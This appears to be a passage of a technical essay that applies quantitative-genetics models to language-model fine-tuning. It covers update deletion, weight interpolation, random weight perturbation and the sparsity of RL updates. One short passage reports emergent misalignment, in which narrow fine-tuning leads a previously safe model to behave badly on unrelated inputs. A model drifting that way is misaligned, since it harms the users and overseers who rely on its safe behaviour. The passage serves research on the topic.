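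Gradient descent, the procedure that trains language models, resembles selection in this respect because each step makes small changes to many weights in directions that improve the training score. If 10,000 small changes each shift a behaviour by one unit in the same direction, the total shift is 10,000 units, whereas shifts in random directions would typically add up to about 100. Hayward and Sella's long second phase also suggests that continued training might redistribute the causes of a behaviour after its score has levelled off, though nobody seems to have checked.

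### Estimating the number of effects from the spread

Suppose that an update changes a behaviour score by $B$ in total, and that it consists of $M$ parts that each contribute $B/M$. If a hybrid keeps each part with probability 1/2, the average score is halfway between the parents. Each part adds $(B/M)^2/4$ to the variance, so the standard deviation across hybrids is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{M \cdot \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{B}{M}\right)^2} = \frac{B}{2\sqrt{M}}.$$

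This is $0.16B$ for 10 parts and $0.005B$ for 10,000. If fine-tuning raised a refusal rate from 20% to 80%, the refusal rates of hybrids would typically differ from 50% by 9.5 percentage points with 10 parts and by 0.3 points with 10,000.

Solving for $M$ gives the Castle–Wright estimate, $M = B^2/4\sigma^2$, the same formula as in the cross of layers. It equals the effective number of effects when the effects add and have the same sign. It equals the true number if the effects are also equal in size, hybrids inherit the parts independently, and the researcher has subtracted the measurement noise from $\sigma^2$.

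Most violations make the estimate too low. Unequal effects lower it because small effects count for less, and linkage lowers it because parts that are always inherited together count as one. Effects of opposite sign lower it more. If 6,000 parts each raise a score by one unit and 4,000 each lower it by one, the estimate is 400 instead of 10,000. Interactions between pairs of parts also lower it. Neher and Shraiman (2011), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits*, show that the variance over all possible hybrids is a sum of squares, with one term for each locus and one for each interaction. Pairwise interactions therefore add to the variance, but in their coding they cancel out of the gap between the two parents.

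The bias could be extreme for side effects, meaning behaviour changes that training didn't aim for. There is no obvious reason why the parts of an update would all push a side effect in the same direction. If the signs of their effects are random, the estimate averages 1, whether the true number of causes is 10 or 10 million. A side effect with millions of tiny causes could therefore look as if it had only one. We could catch this mistake by looking at the distribution of the hybrids' behaviour, because a single cause splits the hybrids into two groups, while many small causes produce a bell curve.

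Interactions among more layers can instead push the estimate up. If a behaviour needs ten particular tuned layers at once, the hybrids' scores vary very little and the estimate comes out at about 256. The hybrids' average shows the problem, because it is almost at the base model's score instead of halfway between the base and tuned models' scores. A researcher should therefore compare the average with that midpoint before using the formula.

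Measurement noise also limits how large a count the researcher can estimate. Suppose the researcher scores 400 hybrids on 2,000 fresh requests each. With a refusal rate near 50%, sampling alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 1.1 points, much larger than the 0.3 points expected from 10,000 parts. If the scores vary no more than sampling predicts, the researcher can conclude that there are more than about 5,000 equal parts, but can't distinguish 10,000 from 10 million.

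### Deleting most of an update at random

*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced a procedure close to this test, though its purpose was to make weight updates smaller and easier to combine. The procedure, called DARE for "drop and rescale", deletes entries of the update at random. If a share $q$ of the entries remains, DARE multiplies each one by $1/q$, so the expected update is unchanged. After supervised fine-tuning, models performed about as well with 90% or even 99% of their update entries deleted.

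For $M$ equal, additive parts, the standard deviation after rescaling is $B\sqrt{(1-q)/(qM)}$:

| Number of equal parts | Half kept | 10% kept | 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10B | 0.30B | 0.99B |
| 10,000 | 0.01B | 0.03B | 0.10B |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001B | 0.003B | 0.01B |

If the behaviour depended on 100 weights, the result of deleting 99% of them would depend heavily on which ones happened to remain. The behaviour's survival after a 99% deletion therefore suggests that at least thousands of weights contribute, as long as their effects roughly add and the test is sensitive enough to detect a loss. A benchmark might miss a loss if the model is much more capable than the benchmark requires.

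DARE doesn't always work. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) set out to explain its failures, and *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) derives a formula for the damage. The formula measures damage by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. Relative to the divergence that the whole update causes, the expected damage is approximately

$$\frac{1-q}{q} \cdot \frac{\sum_i F_{ii}\Delta_i^2}{\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j},$$

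where $\Delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$ and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to small changes in the weights, singly and in pairs. The numerator is the effect the changes would have, on average, if their signs were random, and the denominator is the effect they actually have together. Deletion does little damage when the changes achieve far more together than they would with random signs.

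If only one output matters, this fraction is exactly $1/N_{\text{eff}}$, where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of effects, with each weight counted as a part. With many outputs, the inverse of the fraction is a weighted average of their effective numbers. We can therefore use the damage that DARE causes to estimate roughly how many weights contribute.

*What a Weight Update Buys* compares the formula's predictions with the measured damage for six released updates, with 50%, 10% and 1% of the entries kept. For R1-Distill, a model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the damage was 2.1 times the prediction even with half of the entries kept. The formula assumes that changes are so small that higher-order interactions don't matter, and R1-Distill's update is 12% of the size of the weights. The count is probably more trustworthy for small preference and RL updates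 than for large supervised ones.

The deletion also has to be random with respect to whether each weight change helps or hurts. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) tested this by shrinking or enlarging entries according to a sign and scaling the others to compensate. One version used the sign of the weight change, and another used the sign of the weight change multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which indicates whether the change helps or hurts. The paper concludes that performance survives if and only if the editing is random with respect to this product. That is a strong claim to rest on one set of tests, but the infinitesimal model predicts the pattern. Small effects average out under random deletion, as they do in inheritance, but add up when editing favours harmful changes over helpful ones, as they do under selection.

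Newer compression methods treat layers differently. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025), for instance, deletes fewer entries in layers where the update varies more, to preserve information. Uniform random deletion is a better test of how many effects carry the behaviour change, because a method that protects selected parts of the update could succeed even if those parts produced most of the change.

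### Many weights can still mean one direction

An update with a single direction can survive random deletion if it is spread over many weights, so DARE does not show that fine-tuned behaviour has thousands of separate causes.

A rank-one update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix reads one direction of the activations and writes another. Each output is a sum of 4,096 terms. For simplicity, this example assumes that the terms are equal and that all outputs have the same size. If DARE keeps 1% of the entries, each output becomes a sum of about 41 terms, multiplied by 100, with a typical error of 16%. The errors in different outputs are independent, so a later layer that reads the written direction averages over 4,096 of them, which reduces the error to about 0.24%. (The errors are larger if the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel.) In this example, the behaviour survives the loss of 99% of the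 entries even though the original update had only one direction.

The Castle–Wright estimate depends on which unit each coin toss keeps or removes. If hybrids keep or lose individual entries of this update, the standard deviation of the score is about $0.0001B$ and the estimate is 16.8 million. If they keep or lose the whole direction, the standard deviation is $0.5B$ and the estimate is 1. Both estimates are correct because they count different units. DARE provides evidence that many weights contribute, but no evidence about the number of directions.

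BitDelta (2024) compresses an update by keeping only the sign of each entry and giving every entry in a matrix the same size, and it reported little loss of performance. This is evidence against a few exceptionally large entries producing most of the update's effect, because an entry 50 times the common size would lose 98% of its value. If the entries follow a bell curve, the compressed update still points in much the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 means identical directions). But the signs of a rank-one matrix with no zero entries form another rank-one matrix, so this test can't distinguish one direction from many either.

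### Scaling a whole update

Another way to test additivity is to multiply the entire update by a number $\alpha$. If the effects add and each is proportional to its weight change, the behaviour change is also multiplied by $\alpha$, so half the update produces half the change. This test shows the range of $\alpha$ over which the additive approximation holds, but not how many weights contribute, since a single weight with a smooth effect would also pass.

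Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, ran an extensive version on models that write programs. They trained copies of the same model with RL on competitive programming problems, and varied only which tests a program had to pass. The loosest reward used tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, which slow programs can pass, and the strictest used every test. The main model had 32 billion weights, and they repeated part of the work on a model with 7 billion.

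Strict training didn't help the model solve many more hard problems, but it changed how the model failed. In one comparison with three runs per reward, 17.3% of programs exceeded the time or memory limit after training on inputs of up to 1,000 characters, compared with 8.7% after training on all tests. Wrong answers and crashes rose from 37.5% to 49.0%. Some of the slow programs also contained bugs, but the trade-off remained after the researchers reclassified them.

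They then combined a loosely trained model and a strictly trained one:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}.$$

Values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 mix the two models, and values outside that range exaggerate the difference between them. As $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1, slow programs gradually became less common and incorrect ones more common, and the mixtures had the same trade-off as models trained with intermediate rewards. Both trends continued across the wider range from −0.5 to 1.5, while the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat. At more extreme values the model often used up its token allowance without producing a valid answer. The safe range was narrower for the smaller model.

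Extrapolation also made working programs faster on average. On 141 problems that both the strict model and the model at $\alpha = 2$ solved, the programs from the model at $\alpha = 2$ ran 1.14 times as fast on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). Where the strict model's program took more than a second, the speed-up was 1.30. A language model that compared the code attributed 47.9% of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures.

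Average performance changes smoothly with $\alpha$, but results on individual problems can change abruptly. The model solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every value of $\alpha$, never solved 28.5%, and solved the remaining 47.2% only at some values. Some differences between models also extrapolate less well. When Zheng and colleagues combined a model trained to succeed on its first attempt with one trained to succeed at least once in eight, performance again varied smoothly across mixtures of the two, but it had already declined at $\alpha$ = −0.5 and 1.5.

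The weight difference between the loose and strict models was diffuse. In each layer, the ten strongest singular directions accounted for only 10% to 19% of its variance (its total squared size). This squared size was also spread almost evenly over layers 2 to 63 of the 64, numbered from 0, so the effective number of layers by size is around 60. Some of this evenness may be noise, because the difference between two separate training runs includes the random drift of both.

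The effect on behaviour was much less even. Swapping the first 16 and last 16 layers between the two models had almost no effect. Swapping the middle 32 reproduced the entire shift from slow to incorrect programs, and eight of those, layers 24 to 31, accounted for about half of it. If the effects add, the effective number of layers by effect is at most about 24, a value reached when those eight layers share half of the effect equally and the other 24 share the rest equally. The behaviour change therefore involves more than one layer but is far more concentrated than the weight change. Zheng and colleagues didn't report a corresponding test for directions, so the ten strongest might carry most of the effect or almost none of it.

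## What does Fisher's geometric model say about the size of useful changes?

Tiny effects are an unexplained assumption of the infinitesimal model. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, complains that geneticists adopted the assumption for its mathematical convenience. Ronald Fisher had offered an argument for small effects in 1930. His geometric model gives the probability that a random change is an improvement, which falls steeply as the change gets larger or as more traits have to be right at once. Much the same formula applies to random noise in a language model's weights.

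### Why large random changes usually hurt

Fisher treated an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its $n$ traits. One point in this space, the optimum, is the best combination of traits, and fitness depends only on the distance $d$ to it. A mutation moves the organism a distance $r$ in a random direction. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the line to the optimum, the new squared distance is $d^2 - 2drc + r^2$. The mutation therefore helps only if $c > r/(2d)$.

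In a space with many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given line. The cosine $c$ roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the probability that the mutation helps is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2d}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. (Fisher wrote $d$ for twice this distance, so his version has no 2.)

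If $d = 1$ and there are 100 traits, a mutation of size 0.1 helps with probability 0.31, and one of size 0.4 with probability 0.02. Raising the number of traits to 10,000 lowers the probability for a mutation of size 0.1 to about 3 in 10 million. A small enough mutation helps almost half the time, however many traits there are.

Mutations are harmful on average. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses a version of the model in which performance is minus half the squared distance from the optimum. The change in performance from a mutation of size $m$ is then roughly normally distributed, with mean $-m^2/2$. The spread around that mean grows only in proportion to $m$, so as mutations get larger, the average harm outweighs the benefit of happening to point toward the optimum.

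If the number of traits rises from 100 to 10,000, mutations have to be ten times smaller to keep the same 31% chance of helping. Geneticists call this the cost of complexity. It slows adaptation even more than the formula suggests, because the mutations that do help also bring smaller gains. In Fisher's model, the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as $1/n$.

J. B. S. Haldane objected that real traits don't all matter equally. Waxman and Welch (2005), in *Fisher's Microscope and Haldane's Ellipse*, addressed this by letting the strength of selection differ between traits. If selection on most traits is very weak, the effective number of dimensions can be far smaller than the number of traits. This matters for language models, which have billions of weights.

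### A few large steps and many small ones

Fisher concluded that adaptation consists of small changes, but he did not account for how easily a favourable mutation, which starts in one individual, can disappear by chance before it spreads. Motoo Kimura pointed out in 1983 that larger favourable mutations are more likely to survive this stage, so mutations of intermediate size are the most likely to be both favourable and survive. If the chance of survival is proportional to size, for example, the most common size among successful mutations is about $1.5d/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.15 for 100 traits and $d = 1$.

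Orr then looked at all the steps a population takes towards the optimum, and found that their sizes follow a roughly exponential distribution, with a few large steps and many small ones. The first steps can be fairly large, but as the population gets closer, $d$ shrinks, and so does the size of mutation that is likely to help.

In one set of simulations, Orr started populations with 25 traits at distance 1 from the optimum and drew mutations with an average size of 0.1. The sizes of the successful steps followed a nearly exponential distribution whether he stopped after 75%, 90% or 95% of the distance. The same was true for many other distributions of mutation sizes, as long as small mutations were more common than large ones and the average mutation was small compared with the starting distance.

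If $M$ steps have exponentially distributed sizes, the effective number of steps, calculated from each step's share of the total size, is about $M/2$, and the largest fifth account for about half of the total. Orr's result therefore rules out steps of equal size, but it is compatible with both 10 steps and 10,000.

Orr thought the evidence already favoured large effects. In at least three orders of insects, resistance to the insecticide cyclodiene involves the same change to the same gene. The differences between maize and its wild ancestor, teosinte, involve as few as five loci. Orr knew that small studies exaggerate effects, but argued that this wasn't a serious problem for a study that compared two monkeyflower species using about 500 plants. He was probably right that the large effects it found were real, but King and Long's fruit-fly simulations suggest that a sample of that size would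 miss many of the small ones.

There is less direct evidence on the order of steps. *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus* reports an experiment in which the gains became progressively smaller. An exponential decline fitted slightly better than a straight line, but three steps were too few to rule out either.

The result also depends on the optimum staying still. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* found that when the optimum moves, more complex organisms take larger steps, the reverse of the usual result. Helpful mutations are rarer in complex organisms, so the population falls further behind the optimum before one appears.

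### The same formula for a model's loss

Suppose we add independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight of a language model. Let $L$ be the loss on some task, a measure of error that is lower for better models. For small noise $\varepsilon$, the change in loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx g\cdot\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top} H \varepsilon.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss in each direction, and $H$ is the matrix of curvatures, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. The slope term is as likely to be positive as negative, and its standard deviation is $\sigma\|g\|$. The curvature term averages $\sigma^2\,\text{tr}(H)/2$, where the trace $\text{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. If many directions are curved, the curvature term stays close to its average, and the probability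 that the noise lowers the loss is

$$P \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sigma\,\text{tr}(H)}{2\|g\|}\right).$$

Fisher's formula is the special case in which every direction has the same curvature $h$. If the best weights are a distance $d$ away, then $\|g\| = hd$ and $\text{tr}(H) = nh$, so the fraction becomes $\sigma n/2d$. The noise has length about $r = \sigma\sqrt{n}$, so the fraction is about $r\sqrt{n}/2d$.

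If the loss curved equally in every direction, random noise would almost never improve a large model. For a billion weights, $\sigma = 0.001$ and $d = 1$, the fraction is 500,000 and $P$ is effectively zero. If only $k$ directions are curved and the loss is flat in all the others, the trace is $kh$ and $k$ replaces $n$ in the formula, so $P$ no longer depends on the number of weights. With the same noise and $d = 1$, measured within the curved directions, $P$ is 0.31 for 1,000 curved directions and 3 in 10 million for 10,000.

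Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning is closer to this second case. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that fine-tuning worked about as well when they restricted it to a space with far fewer dimensions than the model has weights. That would be very unlikely if a good solution required billions of directions to be right.

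Cognizant's *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests evolution strategies, a training method that tries random perturbations of the weights and combines them according to how well they score. For models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the benefit of trying more perturbations levelled off at around 30 to 40, regardless of model size. With 30 perturbations of a model with 7 billion weights, the combined step would have a cosine of about 0.00007 with the true gradient, so it would be almost entirely noise. The step can still work if most of that noise falls in flat directions, where it does no harm.

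In the same experiments, performance rose quickly, peaked and then declined. The formula predicts a similar pattern for noise of a fixed size. As training approaches the optimum, $\|g\|$ shrinks, and noise that was tolerable earlier begins to lower performance.

### Do large models have experts all around them?

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried random noise on a much larger range of models. They define solution density as the probability that noise raises a model's score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

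$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[s(\theta+\varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. They used $\sigma = 0.001$ and tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On the GSM8K mathematics questions, the share of 500 perturbed models that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

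Gan and Isola conclude that large pretrained models sit in a "thicket" of task experts. But the rise from 0% to around 60% might be mainly because large models tolerate noise better. In the formula above, $P$ approaches one half as noise becomes harmless, and counting ties pushes the share higher. The models also answered with some randomness, so a perturbation with no effect would often match or beat the original by chance. The density for gains of at least 5% is more informative, and it also rose steadily with model size.

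Gan and Isola also report that the perturbations are specialists, meaning that they improve one task and hurt others. They ranked 500 perturbed models on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. They computed 1 minus the average correlation between tasks, and this measure rose with model size. For example, some groups of perturbed models did well at mathematics and badly at chemistry. However, a value of 1 means only that results on different tasks are unrelated, which chance would also produce. In small models, damaging noise probably hurts every task together, and that alone would make results correlate across tasks.

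To use the thicket, they generated 5,000 perturbed models, kept the 50 that scored best on 200 examples, and combined those models' answers to each new question by vote. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on Countdown by 20.2 points. They found the method competitive with standard RL methods given the same amount of computation, although the RL-trained models gave one answer per question instead of 50. Part of the gain came from better formatting. For a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K, only the answer's format improved on 19.0% of the questions, while a wrong answer became right on 12.3%.

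A smaller experiment fits the formula well. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves and then tested noisy copies of it on straight lines. When the network had been trained on many kinds of curve, some copies predicted lines better than the original. When it had been trained only on lines, noise didn't improve its predictions, as expected when the weights are already at the optimum and the gradient is close to zero. When the network was untrained, noise barely changed its predictions.

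In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (October 2026) reproduced the gains from voting and showed that these gains don't depend on changing all the weights. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% by itself and 90.8% with the full method. Perturbing a single layer recovered much of this gain, and perturbing any one component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of it.

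Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added noise to the token scores instead. Each voter was the same model with a fixed random number added to its score for each possible next token, so that it slightly favoured some tokens over others. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to all the weights, with the same number of candidates, gave 74.7%. When they repeated the comparison with Gan and Isola's own code, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and noise in the token scores did better in three and worse in three.

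For strong models, even selecting the perturbations was often unnecessary. A vote among 50 random answers from the unmodified OLMo model scored 92.0% on Countdown, about the same as the 91.8% from selected perturbations. Selection did help a weaker model with 1.5 billion weights, which scored 24.9% with the vote and 33.2% with selected perturbations.

The supposed experts also improved much less on new questions. The best single perturbed model gained 11 points on the 200 Countdown questions used for selection but only 2.4 points on the test set. This is the Beavis effect again, because luck can shift a score on 200 questions by about 3 points, and the best of several thousand such scores can easily be 10 points too high. In a separate check on 200 new questions, the selected models averaged 69.7%, random perturbations averaged 69.4%, and the original model scored 67.7%.

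The voting method works, but its success is no longer good evidence that the surrounding weights contain experts. The measured rise in solution density with model size still stands, since Dufour and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion weights and didn't try to overturn it. It is much more doubtful that those perturbations are experts in any useful sense. The reply did not repeat the test of specialisation across tasks, so it neither confirms nor refutes that claim. Dufour and colleagues add that useful structure may still exist near the pretrained weights.

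Their experiments also indicate roughly when the effects of weight changes add. A linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes that noise made to the model's preferred next token at $\sigma = 0.001$, but only 47.2% at $\sigma = 0.004$. These figures are for random noise, and a fine-tuning update of the same length could behave differently because its changes are coordinated.

### Gradient descent doesn't guess

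The analogy with mutation fails because gradient descent computes which way to go, while evolution relies on random mutations that happen to help. In Fisher's model with 10,000 traits and $d = 1$, a random step of size 0.1 has a 3 in 10 million chance of helping. A step of the same size straight towards the optimum always helps, as does any step in that direction smaller than 2, no matter how many traits there are.

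The same is true of a model's loss. A step directly down the gradient $g$ lowers the loss if it is shorter than $2\|g\|/h_g$, where $h_g$ is the curvature in that direction. This limit doesn't include the number of weights. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited batch of examples, so each step also has a random part, and the cost of complexity applies to that part.

Fisher's argument therefore gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to work through small effects. Orr's exponential distribution doesn't apply to fine-tuning either, because it comes from selection among random mutations of different sizes. In gradient descent, the learning rate and the gradient determine the size of each change.

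Early in fine-tuning, plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient $g_i$. The resulting drop in loss is proportional to the gradient times the change, so each weight contributes in proportion to $g_i^2$. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 1, their shares of the improvement are 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective number of effects is 1.22. Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales the changes so that weights with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones. The shares are then closer to 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective number is 1.6. The choice of optimiser alone can make a behaviour change look more or less concentrated.

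### Why training on one thing changes another

Fisher's model assumes that every mutation can affect every trait, an extreme form of pleiotropy. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* explains that a mutation that affects more traits is more likely to damage at least one of them. However, *The genetic architecture of repeated local adaptation to climate* cites evidence from mice, nematodes and yeast that pleiotropic genes also tend to have larger effects on each trait, which may offset this disadvantage.

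Fine-tuning has side effects too. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call unexpected changes on inputs that the training wasn't about "fine-tuning spillover". In one case they cite, researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. In emergent misalignment, training a previously safe model on a narrow set of examples makes it behave badly on a much wider range of inputs.

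If updates pointed in random directions, this should hardly ever happen. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) works out the random case as a baseline. Suppose a model's safe behaviour depends on 100 directions out of a billion. On average, only one ten-millionth of a random update's squared length would lie in those directions, so the update would almost certainly be harmless. Real fine-tuning updates aren't random, so they depart systematically from this baseline.

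A model with four weights shows why. It multiplies each input number by the corresponding weight and adds the results. Suppose we want to raise the output for the input $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ by 4. Gradient descent finds the smallest update that does this, which adds 1 to every weight. The update also changes the output for $(2, 1, -1, -1)$, which we never trained on, by $2 + 1 - 1 - 1 = 1$. The output for $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ doesn't change. Spillover in this model depends on how far an input points in the same direction as the one we trained on.

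A smaller update doesn't necessarily change other outputs less. If all the input numbers were ten times larger, adding 0.1 to each weight would raise the first output by 4. The update would be a tenth of the size, but the second output would still change by 1. Keeping only an update's strongest direction may not help either, if that direction also causes the overlap.

The four weights contribute 2, 1, −1 and −1 to the change in the second output. These mixed signs make the Castle–Wright estimate far too low for side effects.

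Awasthi and colleagues extend this reasoning to models whose output isn't a weighted sum by comparing the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. Two texts with nothing obvious in common can have similar gradients, and then training on one will change the output for the other. The paper measures how much a step of fixed length, in a direction that the training examples can push the weights, changes the outputs for other inputs. If every such step changes those outputs by at least $\gamma$ on average, then the average squared change on the other inputs is at least proportional to $\gamma^2$ times the average squared change on the training examples.

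In their experiments on linear and simple non-linear models, this overlap predicted spillover, while the distance between inputs did not. The theorem covers training with squared error on a few examples, provided the weights move only slightly. It weakens as the number of examples grows, because a single direction with little response is enough to make $\gamma$ small. It also treats every change in output alike, so it can explain why training on bird names would affect other answers, but not why those answers would sound as if they came from the 19th century.

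## Does reinforcement learning change only a small share of the weights?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that most weights stay the same during RL, even though gradient descent can adjust every weight at every step. They compared published models before and after RL and measured update sparsity, the share of weights that hadn't changed. It ranged from 68.5% to 96.0% across models, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. The result held for seven training methods, including DPO, which they count as RL. Even after more than 8,000 steps of RL, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

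The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix. The main exception was the layer normalisation weights, which rescale activations and hardly changed. The updates also had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, though rank counts even very weak directions.

Even the sparsest update in the comparison changed about 280 million weights, 4% of the model's 7 billion. Sparsity also measures only how many weights changed, so it doesn't show whether a few of them caused most of the difference in behaviour.

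Mukherjee and colleagues think so few weights change mainly because the model is trained on text it was already likely to write. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). Some of these comparisons used published models, which may differ in other ways, such as their learning rates.

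Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, give a theoretical reason why familiar text might matter. They prove that

$$|g_i| \le s\,\sqrt{F_i},$$

where $g_i$ is the average gradient for weight $i$ and $F_i$ is the output's sensitivity to that weight, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In SFT, $s$ grows as the training examples depart from what the model would write. In RL, it depends on how much the reward varies between the model's answers. If $s$ is moderate, weights with little influence on the output have small gradients. However, Adam largely evens out differences in gradient size, so the bound can't explain by itself why so many weights stay the same.

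### How bfloat16 rounds small changes away

The models in the comparison store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the spacing grows with the size of the number. The spacing is about 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16.

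If a weight $w$ starts at one of these values, a change of less than half the spacing rounds back to where it started. Half the spacing is between $|w|/512$ and $|w|/256$, and Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, use $|w|/256$ as a rule of thumb. Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, and 0.000003 is a common learning rate for RL. A single step can therefore change only weights smaller than about

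$$256 \times 0.000003 \approx 0.0008.$$

In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than this.

Larger weights can still change over several steps, because training software usually keeps a master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format (fp32). The optimiser adds each step to the master copy, and the software rounds the result to bf16 whenever the model processes text. Near 0.01, for example, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.00006 apart, so the master copy has to move by 0.00003 before the rounded weight changes. That takes about ten steps of 0.000003 in the same direction. (The rule of thumb gives 13.)

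Without a master copy, the model loses these small steps permanently. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training directly in bf16 needs a larger learning rate to compensate, which suggests that the small steps contribute to learning.

Mukherjee and colleagues also applied their own threshold, counting two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are closer together than that, so a weight could change and still count as unchanged. Small weights also change most easily in bf16. When they lowered the tolerance to 0.00000001, the share of unchanged weights in their sparsest model fell from 96.0% to 71.8%, so the number of changed weights rose from about 280 million to about 2 billion. For another model the share fell from 80.8% to 52.5%, but for DeepSeekMath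 it barely changed.

### A recount, and where the changes are

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement on newer models with a tolerance proportional to the size of each weight, which is equivalent to checking whether the stored bf16 numbers are identical. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The choice of tolerance therefore doesn't explain the gap between RL and SFT, but in several RL models more than half of the weights had changed.

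They explain the sparsity in three parts. Each RL step can change the model's output probabilities only slightly. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers the update towards some weights more than others. Finally, bf16 rounding removes the smallest changes, so weights that received only very small updates appear unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as expected under this explanation.

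They also found that RL tended not to change what they call principal weights, the entries that are largest when a matrix is rebuilt from only its strongest directions. Changes were more common among weights close to zero. This second pattern is hard to interpret, because small weights are easier to change in bf16 even if the training doesn't target them.

Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the attention matrices in a 4-billion-weight model without changing its outputs. They then trained it with RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others. They take this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where changes happen. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore change at different weights after the same kind of training, so which weights change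 depends partly on how they happen to represent the model's computation. This is a reason not to treat individual weights as the natural units of behaviour.

### Sparse in bf16, dense in fp32

In February 2026, Miahi and Belilovsky attributed the sparsity to rounding combined with low learning rates. They trained five models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights and compared the bf16 weights before and after each step. About 99% of the weights stayed the same, even though about 99% had a non-zero gradient. This is for a single step, so it isn't comparable with the 36% to 92% for a whole training run. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made their RL runs unstable, so RL has to use steps so small that bf16 mostly rounds them away. They also cite work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which training entirely in fp32 eliminated the sparsity.

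Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, made the most direct comparison in May. They trained a 30-billion-weight model with RL and measured how many weights changed between one transfer of the weights to the text-generating machines and the next. The answer depended almost entirely on the number format:

| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |
| bf16 (16 bits) | 0.61% |
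| FP16 (16 bits, more of them for digits) | 2.43% |
| fp32 (32 bits) | 99.46% |

Four other RL set-ups gave similar figures for bf16 and fp32. The few bf16 changes were spread over about 94% of the matrices and other weight arrays, and many recurred in the same positions. By the tenth transfer, roughly three-quarters of the changed positions had already changed.

Zhu and colleagues rightly object that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because their software kept fp32 copies of the weights in which small steps could accumulate. At 0.000003 per step, 400 steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.0012, enough to change almost any weight in these models. Many weights are still unchanged after long runs, so their steps probably cancel out to a large extent. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged weights falls as RL continues, while in one run that Mukherjee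 and colleagues followed, it levelled off at around 80%.

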